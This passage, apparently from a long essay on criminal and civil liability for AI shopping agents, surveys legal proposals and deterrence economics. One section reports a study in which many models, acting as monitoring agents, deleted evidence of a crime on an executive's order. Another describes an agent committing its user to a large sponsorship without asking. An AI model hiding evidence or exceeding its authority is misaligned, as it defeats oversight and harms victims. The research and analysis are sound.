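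An Australian prosecutor would have had a better case against the company, because the single operator, the disabled brakes and the unanswered email are evidence of what its managers tolerated. The hotel group has no individual like Vasquez to charge. If it appointed a clerk to approve the agent's orders, and she clicked through 400 a day without reading them, prosecutors could charge her, but her guilt would not make the group guilty under Britain's senior-manager rule.

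## Proposals to close the gap

If a firm appoints a clerk to approve its purchasing agent's orders, prosecutors have someone to charge. Most purchasing agents have no such clerk, so if an agent buys something illegal that nobody wanted or expected, there may be no guilty person on the buying side. Some scholars would fill this gap by punishing the software, and others by expanding the liability of the people and firms around it.

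### How large the gap is

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) tries to measure the gap, mainly under English law. He imagines an agent that plans a crime and hires people through labour platforms such as Fiverr to do the physical work. Agents already hire people for harmless errands. On RentAHuman, a site built for this, one agent advertised for someone to meet its user at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi.

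Krook describes five scenarios and asks whether each of four parties would be criminally liable. In the first, someone tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. In the others, the deployer wants a crime, cannot be identified, acts with a group, or uses a whole team of agents. These are his answers:

| Scenario | Deployer | Agent | Developer | Person the agent hires |
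|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeds a lawful instruction | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| Deployer wants a crime | Yes | No | Possibly, if negligent | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the deployer | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several deployers act together | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Team of agents | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

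Krook finds clear liability in one of the twenty outcomes, where the deployer sets out to commit a crime. In ten others, liability depends on the party's knowledge, intent or negligence, though he rates it as unlikely for two developers in this group. He finds no liability in the remaining nine.

The count of nine outcomes without liability makes the gap look larger than it is. Five of the nine belong to the agent, which no court can convict, just as no court can convict a tool used in a burglary. A sixth is the deployer whom nobody can identify, a problem that also arises in burglaries. The remaining three are the deployer and the developer when an agent exceeds a lawful instruction, and the developer when a team of agents commits the crime. These three matter only if everyone else in the same row of the table is innocent.

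Krook also assumes that the offence requires intent when he answers "no" for the deployer in the first row. Under British drug law, someone who merely had reason to suspect can be convicted, and the ban on disguised stun guns does not require even that. His table also leaves out the seller. Whoever sold the ecstasy in the dormitory purchase is guilty, though the police may not be able to reach them.

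Abbott and Sarch define the gap more narrowly. Their hard AI crimes include cases where too many people contributed to the software for a court to trace the harm to any of them, and cases where several people made mistakes too small to punish. They don't estimate how often these crimes happen, but they argue that the frequency should decide how much the law changes, and that one a decade would justify much less change than one a day. In 2019 they had no evidence that hard AI crimes were common.

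### Convicting the software

Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli criminal law professor, is the best-known advocate of punishing software. In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) he set out three models. The first treats the program as the innocent agent of a programmer or user who wanted the crime. The second covers a programmer or user who did not want the crime, if it was a natural and probable consequence of their actions. Abbott and Sarch point out that American courts normally apply that phrase to someone who has already helped with a different crime. Applying it to a merely careless user, as Hallevy does, amounts to liability for negligence, which most drug offences do not allow.

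Under the third model, the program itself is guilty if it meets every element of the offence. Hallevy notes that the law already convicts companies and argues that there is "no substantive legal difference" between convicting a company and convicting a program. He would replace execution with deleting the software, and prison with switching it off for a fixed period.

Only the third model would assign criminal liability for the dormitory purchase. The first requires a person who wanted the ecstasy, and the second requires a person who could have foreseen the purchase. Under the third, the agent would be guilty if it had identified the listing as ecstasy and then bought it, and the court could order its deletion.

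Hallevy's comparison with companies is weak for this purpose. A company consists of people, whose states of mind courts can attribute to it and who may behave better after a fine. Abbott and Sarch observe that in a hard AI crime there may be no person whose guilty mind a court could attribute to the AI.

### Abbott and Sarch's case for punishment, and against it

Abbott and Sarch make a more careful case for punishing software before rejecting the idea. Under the theory they adopt, a punishment must do some good, respect the limits that justice sets, and be better than the alternatives.

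Convicting an agent would do good mainly through its effect on people. Today's agents do not respond to the threat of prosecution, so convicting one would not deter other agents. But if a court ordered an agent destroyed, its owner and developer would lose something valuable, which would give other owners and developers a reason to take more care. A conviction might also assure victims that the state takes their injury seriously.

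There are two objections of justice to punishing software itself. The first is that it is wrong to punish the innocent. Abbott and Sarch think this rule does not protect software, which has no feelings or wellbeing. The second is that criminal law exists to condemn guilt, and a machine cannot be guilty. They answer that the law judges guilt mostly by whether someone's conduct showed too little regard for interests the law protects. A company that learns its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water and changes nothing is guilty in this sense, whatever its employees feel. A program built to take account of legal limits could be guilty in the same sense if it acted as if they didn't matter.

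Courts would also need a way to decide what a program intended or knew. Abbott and Sarch suggest that a program has the purpose of causing a result if it looks for ways to make the result more likely and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. They suggest that it knows a fact if it consistently behaves as though the fact were true, for example by confirming it when asked and changing its plans if the fact turns out to be false. The dormitory agent would meet the test for purpose if it found one ecstasy listing sold out and looked for another.

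Abbott and Sarch reject the proposal to convict software at the last step of their analysis, when they compare it with the alternatives. Legislators would have to give software legal personality, then either drop the voluntary act requirement for software or invent machine equivalents of the guilty mind. Trials would need expert evidence on how each program worked. Convictions might encourage people to see software as human. Abbott and Sarch also fear that granting software legal status would lead to its gaining rights. American companies began with few rights, and in 2010 the Supreme Court let them spend without limit on independent political advertising.

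Abbott and Sarch's own account of deterrence raises a stronger objection. If destroying the agent deters crime because its owner loses money, the owner bears the punishment, and in a hard AI crime the owner is innocent by definition. Abbott and Sarch reply that a fine on a company also hurts innocent shareholders, and that prison hurts a prisoner's children. But those harms are side effects of punishing a guilty party. Software feels nothing, so punishing it would harm only its owner.

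### What a sanction would mean to a shopping agent

In *"Hard AI Crime": The Deterrence Turn* (2024), Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor ask whether a penalty could deter software, setting aside whether software can be guilty. Krook quotes their proposal for "a new punitive regime, separate from criminal law". If a program weighs penalties against gains, a large enough penalty should change what it does, even though it cannot feel shame.

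Suppose an agent told to buy sleeping tablets as cheaply as possible can get them for $30 from a licensed pharmacy or $12 from an unlicensed one. Breaking the law saves $18. If the authorities catch one illegal order in a hundred, a penalty above $1,800 makes the unlicensed pharmacy more expensive on average, so an agent that counted the penalty would choose the licensed one.

Penalising an agent can deter it only if the agent treats a penalty as a setback to its goal, detects that the order risks one, and still exists when the authorities impose the penalty.

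Making the agent take a penalty into account is the easiest part. A regulator could deduct the penalty from the agent's budget, and an agent told to make $200 last a month would have a reason to avoid that. But the $200 belongs to the deployer, so the regulator would be fining a person for the program's choice. Making the agent recognise the risk is harder. In the cheap-medicine purchase, the agent may mistake an unlicensed pharmacy for an ordinary shop, and a penalty can't deter a mistake that the agent doesn't notice. The dormitory agent is a better candidate for deterrence, since it may have identified the ecstasy correctly and only misjudged whether students needed it.

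Krook focuses on the last condition. If a regulator punishes one running copy of an agent, the user can open a new session and place the same order again. Punishing the whole model would penalise millions of copies that did nothing wrong. Agents can also copy themselves or pass information to other agents. Krook discusses a proposal by Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein for an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that would hold a user's agents and money they could lose, and tie them to an identified person. This would give the regulator a lasting entity to fine, but it would again depend on the human owner, who could keep very little money in it.

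The most serious difficulty is that a developer who could make an agent avoid penalties could usually make it avoid illegal purchases directly. Abbott and Sarch similarly argue that programming an agent to obey the law in advance may work better than programming it to react to a conviction. Krook describes a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to require agents to be "law-following" by design. A penalty has an advantage where the law is hard to reduce to a list. For example, an agent could weigh the chance that a tablet needs a prescription against the saving.

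### Someone who answers for the agent

Abbott and Sarch prefer to change the law that applies to people. They suggest a statute modelled on the federal hacking law that would punish malicious or reckless uses of AI, and perhaps failures to design, test and monitor it responsibly. They admit that this would do little about hard AI crimes, because the offences still require a culpable person.

Their more original idea is a Responsible Person for each AI system, who would have a legal duty to supervise it. They first consider a public register, with a penalty for running an unregistered system, like the offence of driving without a licence. But nobody can tell in advance which programs might break the law unforeseeably, so the register would have to include nearly all of them. They think a default rule might work better. If the system is a commercial product, its manufacturer or supplier would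 be responsible. Otherwise it would be the owner, or the developer if there is no owner, or the user if nobody can identify a developer. The parties could agree otherwise, but suppliers should not be able to pass the responsibility on to consumers.

The Responsible Person would commit a crime by negligently failing in the duty. In the dormitory purchase, that person is the company that supplied the agent. A prosecutor would ask what the company did when the agent began buying from sites other than Amazon. If the agent shopped on unfamiliar sites for two months and nobody at the company looked, the company may have failed in its duty to monitor, even though nobody could have predicted that the agent would buy ecstasy. The proposal therefore covers some cases that ordinary negligence misses, because the duty to supervise the agent does not depend on foreseeing the particular crime.

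If the company did monitor the agent properly, the purchase is still nobody's crime. Abbott and Sarch consider closing this gap by making the Responsible Person strictly liable, perhaps punishable only by fines, but they have "serious reservations" and conclude that the problem is not yet large enough to justify it. They also leave the duties largely undefined, though they reject the broadest version, an offence of building any system that could foreseeably do serious harm, because most early developers of the internet would have committed it.

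Abbott and Sarch are more willing to extend civil liability, including strict liability, which they find less troubling when nobody gets a criminal record. An alternative is a compensation fund like the American one for vaccine injuries, which a tax on vaccines pays for. They also describe a fatal version of the dormitory purchase, in which an agent that buys class materials for Harvard students learns from their discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material, and students die. The families could claim from the supplier or the fund. Neither remedy does much about ecstasy that harms nobody, although a government agency could bring the civil case where there is no victim.

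### Strict liability for known dangers

Krook would go further than Abbott and Sarch. He proposes strict liability for deployers, and for the people their agents hire, where the danger is common knowledge. Developers would be strictly liable for systemic risks (large-scale harm to a society, its economy or its infrastructure), as chemical manufacturers are for pollution. He would also make it an offence to knowingly get round an agent's safeguards, and would use Bant's theory of systems intentionality to judge the developer as a company.

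He doubts that requiring a person to approve each decision would work. Agents make too many decisions for anyone to review, and he thinks it is often unclear which ones are critical. People who supervise software also come to rely on it and stop checking.

One of Krook's models for deployers is England's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal can have to pay for the damage it does even if the keeper wasn't careless. A person who knew that an agent was dangerous and lost control of it would answer for the harm in the same way. Krook concedes that the test would "likely involve foreseeability in practice", because a user has no warning about an agent that has never misbehaved. The dormitory deployer would therefore escape responsibility, since the ecstasy purchase was unforeseeable and the danger cannot have been common knowledge.

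The developer would probably also escape liability, because one parcel of ecstasy is not a systemic risk. The developer might be liable if the same fault led a widely used agent to order prescription drugs for thousands of households, since Krook counts harms that build up over time as systemic.

The main objection to strict criminal liability is that it punishes people who have done nothing wrong. Abbott and Sarch quote the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who argues that the injustice lies partly in the conviction itself, because the law has "unjustly portrayed and censured" innocent people as wrongdoers. This weakens the comparison with animals, because the Animals Act makes a keeper pay for damage without making the keeper a criminal, and compensation is easier to justify than conviction. Abbott and Sarch would accept strict criminal liability, if at all, only as a last resort for unusually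 dangerous activities, and they doubt that using AI is one.

Krook replies that strict liability encourages vigilance and deters others. Britain already accepts that argument for guns and for pharmacists who supply medicines on forged prescriptions. But a pharmacist has a chance to catch the forgery before supplying the medicine, whereas a householder whose agent buys the wrong tablets can't check anything until the order has gone through.

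Strict liability is still unjust if it is limited to commonly known dangers. A deployer who ignores such a danger is negligent, so an ordinary negligence offence would be enough to convict her. Strict liability would add only deployers who knew of the danger, took every sensible precaution and were unlucky, and they least deserve a conviction. A defence of reasonable precautions would protect them, but the offence would then be a negligence offence in which the deployer has to show that she was careful.

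The offence of getting round safeguards would apply most naturally to purchases the customer tells the agent to make. A customer who tricks the agent into ordering ecstasy after it has refused would commit the offence as soon as the trick worked, before the agent paid anyone. The offence would add little against him, because he would usually be guilty of an attempt soon afterwards. As Krook acknowledges, the offence could also apply to people who test safeguards for research.

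### Using the agent's design as evidence

Mukherjee and Chang concentrate on evidence, while most of these proposals change who can be guilty. Under their framework, operational agency, a court would study how a system works to judge the people who built, adapted and ran it. They describe it as a "permeable legal fiction", in which the court treats the system as an agent only to examine the people behind it, whereas a company's legal personality often shields its owners.

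A court would look first at the goal the developer built into the system, which may appear in its training data or in its reward function, the score the system is trained to maximise. Designing a system to get round copyright protection is evidence that the developer intended infringement. Instructing it to maximise users' engagement regardless of the consequences suggests recklessness or negligence. The court would then look at the system's predictions. If its logs contain a warning that a planned step was risky, the developer can hardly argue that the result was unforeseeable.

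The system's safeguards are evidence of how much care its makers took. Mukherjee and Chang apply a formula by the American judge Learned Hand, under which omitting a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a filter for drug listings would cost a dormitory supplier $5,000 a year, and without it there is a 1% annual chance of an injury worth $1 million. The expected loss is $10,000 a year, so omitting the filter is careless. Mukherjee and Chang would also divide responsibility by drawing a graph that connects the developer, anyone who adapted the system, the deployer and the user to what happened.

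In the dormitory purchase, the goal of buying necessities cheaply is no evidence that anyone wanted ecstasy. The missing filter is evidence of carelessness, and the logs might contain a warning about the tablets. This evidence could help a civil claimant or a prosecutor charging a negligence offence, and it would also help show that a Responsible Person breached the duty to supervise.

A prediction in a log would not prove the knowledge that American drug law requires, because it does not show that any person was aware of the prediction. Mukherjee and Chang write of "constructive knowledge", which means treating people as knowing what they ought to have known. Civil courts often do this, but a federal drug charge requires more. Their five worked examples concern a car crash, discrimination in housing and in hiring, a policing alert and a price-fixing cartel, so they do not test the framework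 on a crime like drug possession.

Mukherjee and Chang argue that a developer who trains a system on data describing a risk cannot later claim not to have known of it. This part of the framework is too broad. A large language model has learned from a large share of the public internet, including, no doubt, many accounts of people buying ecstasy on the darknet. Under this argument, almost any misconduct by such a model would be foreseeable, and every developer would be at fault for dangers that its staff had never considered.

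### The Reasonable Agent standard

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for tort law, the part of civil law that compensates people for harm. Developers would meet it by building agents that ask for confirmation before any high-risk step, show their sources and how certain they are, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep a log that nobody can secretly alter.

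One of Yao's examples is an agent that overspent. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He told the organisers he could not pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

Yao would have the court read the log to see how the agent got from the instruction to the harm. If the log shows a chain of steps connecting them, as it probably would in Heyneman's case, the agent resembles an independent contractor, who chooses his own methods and whose client is usually not liable for them. The developer or supplier may then be liable for letting the agent take such a step without asking. If the agent adopted its own new goal, it resembles an employee who has abandoned his work for a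 private errand. The user is not responsible, and the developer faces strict product liability for a defective design.

The dormitory purchase probably belongs in the first group. The agent was still trying to buy necessities, so the log should show how it got from the instruction to the tablets. Because buying them has legal consequences, the agent should have asked for confirmation first. A supplier whose agent couldn't ask would be at fault even though nobody had foreseen that it would buy ecstasy, because a confirmation step also catches mistakes its designer never thought of.

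However, the agent will ask for approval only if it recognises the step as risky. Ten tablets for $48 are not a major financial commitment, and an agent that has classed them as a necessity may see no other reason to stop. A developer could avoid the problem by requiring approval for every payment, as Meta and OpenAI do in their shopping products, but users would lose much of the benefit of delegating. Yao accepts that users may start approving every request out of habit, and says his standard still needs testing on real users.

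The logs also have a weakness, because the company that keeps them often has the most to lose from them. Yao proposes that courts draw conclusions against a company whose logs are missing or inadequate, or make it prove its case. Criminal courts have much less freedom to do this, because the prosecution must prove guilt.

The standard would be more useful to criminal law as a list of the Responsible Person's duties. Yao's requirements are concrete enough to check. An investigator could find out whether the dormitory supplier's agent had a confirmation step and a secure log without working out why the agent bought ecstasy.

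### California's rule on autonomy

California has already changed part of its civil law. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Yao explains that they cannot defend themselves simply by showing that the system acted autonomously. They may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was at fault.

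The statute removes an excuse but creates no new liability. If a student in the dormitory took the tablets, fell ill and sued, the supplier could not win by showing that the agent had chosen ecstasy on its own. It could still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the purchase, and on Abbott and Sarch's facts that argument would defeat a negligence claim.

A criminal version of AB 316 would stop a deployer from arguing that the program bought the drugs and he did not. That would change little, since courts are likely to treat the order as his anyway. The law also would not help prosecutors prove what he knew, because a deployer who says he had no idea what his agent had ordered is denying something the prosecution has to prove, rather than using the agent's autonomy as an excuse.

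Legislators could go further and tell jurors to ignore the agent's autonomy when deciding what the deployer knew. A loose precedent is *Montana v. Egelhoff* (1996), in which a divided Supreme Court upheld a state law that barred jurors from considering a defendant's voluntary drunkenness when deciding his state of mind. A legislature might reason that people who choose to delegate their shopping, like people who choose to drink, should bear the consequences. But a drunk defendant carried out the act himself, so jurors can infer his state of mind from what he did. In the cheap-medicine purchase, jurors who ignored the agent's part would have to imagine the householder reading the listing and ordering the tablets herself, and could then convict her on the basis that she knew the contents of a listing she had never read.

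## Which allocation gives people a reason to oversee their agents

If a jury convicted the householder on the basis that she knew the contents of a listing she had never read, other householders could learn only to avoid agents. A better rule would lead somebody to prevent the purchase at a reasonable cost. Who that should be depends on what the deployer, developer and platform can each do and at what cost. Economists have a simple model for working this out.

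### What a penalty has to outweigh

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, gave the model its modern form. People commit an offence when their gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, count the money saved by skipping a precaution as a gain, so the same reasoning covers carelessness. A deployer who cares only about money will check his agent's orders if

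illegal purchases prevented × chance of detection × fine > cost of the checks.

If the authorities detect every offence, a fine equal to the harm is about right, because people then take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. For offences that the authorities detect only some of the time, Polinsky and Shavell divide the harm by the chance of detection, so if that chance is one in ten, the fine should be ten times the harm.

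A deployer can approve orders before the agent pays, or restrict it to sellers he trusts. A developer can log what the agent does and build a filter that refuses illegal goods, and both measures serve every customer. A marketplace can verify a seller's licence, and a payment company can block a seller's account, so one check on a pharmacy, for example, protects everyone whose agent might have found it.

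### A worked example

Suppose an illegal purchase does $50,000 of harm and an agent makes one every five years, or 0.20 a year. The deployer can check orders for $3,000 a year, mostly in time, and the developer can run a filter for $200 a year per deployer. These figures are all invented. The table shows the yearly cost of each combination.

| Precautions | Illegal purchases | Expected harm | Cost of precautions | Total |
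|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Checks only | 0.05 | $2,500 | $3,000 | $5,500 |
| Filter only | 0.08 | $4,000 | $200 | $4,200 |
| Both | 0.01 | $500 | $3,200 | $3,700 |

The total cost is lowest when both the deployer and the developer act. We assume for now that every illegal purchase is detected. If each must pay the full $50,000 per purchase, both will act. With the filter running, the deployer's checks prevent another 0.07 illegal purchases a year, which saves him $3,500 at a cost of $3,000. With the checks in place, the filter prevents another 0.04, which saves the developer $2,000 at a cost of $200.

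If a court splits the harm equally, the developer and the deployer each pay $25,000. The deployer's checks still cost $3,000 but save him only $1,750, so he stops checking. The developer keeps its filter, and the total cost rises to $4,200. An equal split removes the deployer's reason to look at what his agent is buying, even though it seems fair.

An unequal split of the loss can give both parties a reason to take precautions. Checking is worthwhile for the deployer only if it bears at least 86% of the harm, while the filter is worthwhile for the developer at only 10%, so both would act at 88% and 12%. No court could deliberately set the shares that precisely, but the example shows why the party with the more expensive precaution may need to bear most of the loss.

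A contract can sometimes correct a poor allocation. Polinsky and Shavell make this point about employers and employees, who can shift a fine between them through wages. A business that bore the whole $50,000 and checked its orders would pay up to $2,000 a year for the filter, so the developer would be willing to sell it one for $300. A household is less able to bargain this way because it can't tell a good filter from a bad one. A developer that bore the whole loss could ask its customers to check their orders, but it could not easily see whether they had read anything before clicking.

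The result also depends on the harm being large. If the filter is running, checks are worth their cost only when the harm per purchase is above about $42,900. A packet of sleeping tablets probably does far less harm than that, while a gun could do far more. The filter is worth having when the harm per purchase is above about $1,700.

### When few purchases come to light

Suppose instead that the authorities detect one illegal purchase in ten and still fine each party $50,000, so the expected fine for a purchase is $5,000. Even without a filter, checking would save the deployer only $750 a year, so he does not check. The filter costs the developer $200 and still saves $600 a year, and it would remain worthwhile until detection fell to one in thirty. Fines can therefore give developers a reason to filter even when enforcement is poor, but they give deployers a reason to check only when enforcement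 is very good.

In theory, a fine of $500,000 would restore the deployer's incentive to oversee the agent. But few households could pay it, and a fine larger than a person's assets deters no more than a fine equal to them. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that the state can penalise the dangerous act instead of waiting for the harm. In their example, a chemical tank has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. A $1 million fine for using the tank deters as much as a $10 million fine for the spill, and the owner is more likely to be able to pay it.

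In the worked example, a penalty of $3,500 a year for failing to check, if it were certain to be imposed, would give the deployer the same incentive as a penalty of $50,000 per illegal purchase if every one were detected. An inspector can also check whether an agent has a filter far more easily than customs officers can find every parcel. This is the best economic argument for Abbott and Sarch's Responsible Person, whose duty to supervise the agent applies before anything goes wrong.

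Polinsky and Shavell also compare strict liability with fault-based rules, under which someone who met the required standard is not punished. They prefer fault-based rules when the punishment is prison, because prison is costly and people who meet the standard avoid it. When the punishment is a fine, strict liability has an advantage. Even with both precautions in place, the agent does $500 of expected harm a year. Under a fault-based rule neither party pays for that harm, so using an agent looks cheaper than it is and people do it too much. There is therefore a case for making someone pay for the remaining harm without a conviction and keeping prison for people at fault.

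### Rules that make ignorance cheaper

Many of the offences that apply to illegal purchases require knowledge. If a deployer never learns what his agent bought, his expected penalty under American drug law is zero, and raising the fine does not change that. Reading the agent's reports can only make his legal position worse. If he learns that the agent bought ecstasy and promptly destroys it, he is probably safe, but if he reads the report on Monday and still hasn't decided what to do by Friday, he may be guilty. A deployer who never reads the reports faces no penalty unless a prosecutor can prove wilful blindness.

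Negligence rules create a weaker version of the same problem for developers. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes that whoever deploys a model should be criminally and civilly liable for its actions as if they were their own. A commenter points out that under negligence rules, a company that tests its model, finds a risk and releases it anyway has created evidence against itself, so it may prefer not to test. Under a no-fault rule, the company is liable either way, so it has less reason to avoid testing.

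Fault-based rules can discourage testing, especially while there is no agreement on what a careful developer should do. No-fault liability does not fully remove a company's reason to avoid looking for offences, because looking can also make them easier for the authorities to find.

### How a fine can discourage monitoring

In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), Arlen identified this problem in companies that must pay for their employees' crimes. Arlen and Kraakman explain in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) that monitoring lowers a company's expected fines by deterring some employees, but raises them by uncovering more of the remaining crimes and creating records that prosecutors can obtain.

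In their example, five employees break the law if the company does not monitor them, and the authorities detect one offence in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. If it monitors, only three employees offend, but the authorities detect half of the offences, so it expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. The company won't monitor however large the fine is, because a larger fine only increases the extra amount it would pay if it did.

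Even when monitoring lowers the company's fines, it may not lower them enough. Arlen and Kraakman change the example so that monitoring leaves two offenders and a one-in-three chance of detection. The company then expects to pay two thirds of a fine instead of a whole one. If the fine is the harm of one offence divided by the chance of detection, it is three times that harm. Monitoring therefore saves the company an amount equal to the harm of one offence, but spares society three offences. As a result, the company will refuse to pay for some monitoring that would be well worth its cost to society.

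Arlen and Kraakman distinguish this kind of monitoring from preventive measures, which make an offence harder to commit without making it easier to detect. Strict liability works well for prevention, because the company knows its own business best and gains whenever it prevents an offence. Restricting an agent to licensed pharmacies or filtering out drug listings is preventive, while reading the log afterwards is monitoring. A fine under strict liability would therefore encourage the hotel group to set up its agent carefully, but might discourage it from finding out how well the settings worked.

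The problem is probably worse when software does the buying. Monitoring deters employees because they fear getting caught. It doesn't deter a purchasing agent, so reading the agent's log prevents nothing until somebody changes its settings. But one change can correct every copy of the agent, whereas a company has to warn each employee. Much of the value of monitoring an agent therefore depends on whether the person who reads the log has the authority to change the settings.

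American drug law makes the problem worse. The hotel group is probably not guilty while nobody there knows about the zolpidem. If it appoints an analyst to read the agent's log, and she notices the prescription warning but lets the packets go to the shops, her knowledge counts as the group's. Monitoring would then have raised the group's expected fine from nothing to a large sum.

### Credit for compliance

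Arlen and Kraakman propose setting a high penalty and reducing it for companies that monitor, investigate and report. Suppose the fine for an offence is twice the cost of monitoring. In their first example, a company that does not monitor expects to pay one fine. If monitoring excuses it from the fine altogether, it pays only for the monitoring, which is half as much, so it monitors.

Arlen and Kraakman would still make a careful company pay a residual penalty, equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection, so that it had a reason to prevent offences and not merely report them. The federal Sentencing Guidelines have offered reduced fines for compliance since 1991, but Arlen and Kraakman thought the reductions gave companies too little reason to monitor and report. Arlen and Kahan's *Corporate Governance Regulation Through Non-Prosecution* explains that companies that have an effective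 compliance programme, report offences and cooperate now generally avoid a formal conviction.

The Justice Department went further on 10 March 2026, when it issued its first policy on corporate self-reporting to cover all its criminal work except antitrust, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Another law firm, Davis Polk, says that a company that reports its own offence, cooperates fully and puts things right in time will face no prosecution, fine or outside monitor, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as repeated offences.

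Anat Admati, Nathan Atkinson and Paul Pfleiderer argue in *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that such generosity can backfire, because a company can profit from an offence for years and then choose the best moment to report it. A discount large enough to attract reports also makes the offence cheaper to commit. They prefer mandatory monitoring, rewards for whistleblowers and audited reports, which increase detection without reducing the penalty.

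Their objection applies mainly to offences that make money. If a firm's agent accidentally buys ecstasy, the firm gains nothing and would rather have avoided it. If the agent saves the hotel group thousands by using unlicensed pharmacies, the group has a reason to let it continue until somebody notices. Polinsky and Shavell offer a compromise. If an offender has a one-in-ten chance of paying $1,000, the state can charge those who report themselves $99. They will report, because $99 is less than the $100 they would otherwise expect to pay, and the expected penalty barely falls. Similarly, the state should charge the hotel group slightly less for reporting than it would expect to pay for staying silent, rather than waive the penalty.

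Households gain little from credit for compliance because they have no compliance programme and will rarely hire a lawyer to report a parcel of illegal tablets. Smaller deployers would benefit more from a plain rule that anyone who finds illegal goods and promptly hands them in commits no offence.

### Blaming the person nearest the machine

When a complicated system fails, people often blame whoever was closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person absorbs blame and protects the technology's reputation. She writes about public perceptions, not legal liability, but argues that these perceptions can influence official reports and courts.

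One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early headlines blamed human error, and operators had switched off pumps that should have kept running. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from a misleading reading for another tank. The managers had also put up with a recurring pipe blockage for weeks to avoid shutting down the reactor. The operators' mistake came last, under conditions that other people had created.

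Elish also discusses Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver in the Tempe crash, whom prosecutors had not yet charged when Elish wrote. That case only partly fits her argument. Nobody at Uber made Vasquez look at her phone, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly, watching a machine that seldom needs help. Elish cites research showing that pilots' awareness usually falls as automation increases.

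The clerk who approves 400 agent orders a day could easily end up in the same position. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she has 72 seconds for each order, and she may have no way of checking a foreign pharmacy's licence. Prosecuting her will not improve her checks. It could make the firm less careful, because letting a clerk take the blame costs less than a good filter. The penalty should fall on the firm or the manager who set up the process, because they can reduce the number of orders, restrict the sellers or hire another clerk.

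Consumers can be left with the blame in the same way. In 2015 Tesla proposed that its cars would change lanes by themselves once the driver approved the move with the turn signal. Elish thinks this leaves the driver with all the responsibility. An approval button in a shopping app could do the same to a user if it appears with a product picture and a price but no information about the seller. A developer should have to show the user what she is approving before her approval counts as her decision.

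### Logs that an agent can delete

Most ways of rewarding oversight rely on records, which agents may not keep honestly. Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, tested 16 models as an agent monitoring staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm. The agent's instructions were to protect the firm's profits, obey its chief executive and delete messages that might expose the firm to liability. In the messages, an employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to confront the chief executive, and later writes that he is trapped and bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then tells the agent that he has dealt with the man permanently and orders it to delete the man's messages.

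Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each model. Twelve of the 16 models deleted evidence in at least half of their runs, and seven did so in every run. Many models' reasoning explicitly described this as covering up a crime to protect the company. The other four never complied: two Claude models and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs.

The instructions practically invited this behaviour, and the tests date from January 2026, so newer models have since replaced many of those tested. Rivasseau also could not tell whether the four models that refused had recognised that they were being tested. The agents were hiding someone else's crime on a superior's orders, not a purchase of their own. Still, a firm could innocently tell its purchasing agent to "avoid legal problems" and also let it tidy its own records. If the agent then ordered a prescription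 drug, deleting the entry would be one way to follow that instruction.

A rule that gives credit for logging should therefore require the tamper-proof log that Yao proposes. A clean log is weak evidence that an agent has behaved well unless it can be compared with an independent record, such as the receipts that sellers sign under AP2.

### Shell companies and lawful shoppers

People could limit how much they might lose to a fine by setting up a limited company solely to run their agent, as one reply to the forum post predicts they would. If that company has only $2,000, it can't lose more than that to a fine, so it has no financial reason to spend $3,000 on checks to avoid one. Polinsky and Shavell recommend fining the party with more money when an employee or contractor can't pay, and the same reasoning supports making the company's owner or the developer pay.

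A shell company is less useful to someone who wants drugs, because a man who tells his company's agent to buy ecstasy is personally guilty, whoever paid for it. Shell companies therefore weaken strict liability and fines for carelessness much more than they weaken the ordinary law on deliberate purchases. The state could also require anyone who runs an unattended agent to carry insurance, as it requires of drivers.

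Penalties can also discourage people from using agents lawfully. When the deployer and the developer each pay the full $50,000, together they pay an average of $1,000 a year for $500 of expected harm. If the developer passes its costs on, the agent costs the deployer $4,200 a year in precautions and fines, but it costs society only $3,700. A deployer who values the agent at $4,000 a year would give it up, even though it is worth more than it costs society. Mistakes by courts make this worse, because people who fear a wrongful penalty take more precautions than they should.

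A developer that is penalized for every illegal purchase, but loses little when its agent refuses a lawful one, will be tempted to block too many purchases, such as all sleeping tablets, including those that patients have prescriptions for. In the worked example, adding the filter to the deployer's checks saves $1,800 a year overall. If the filter also blocks lawful orders worth more than that to the deployer, it does more harm than good. Regulators could count wrongful refusals as well as illegal purchases when they judge whether a filter is adequate.

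### Civil liability and insurance

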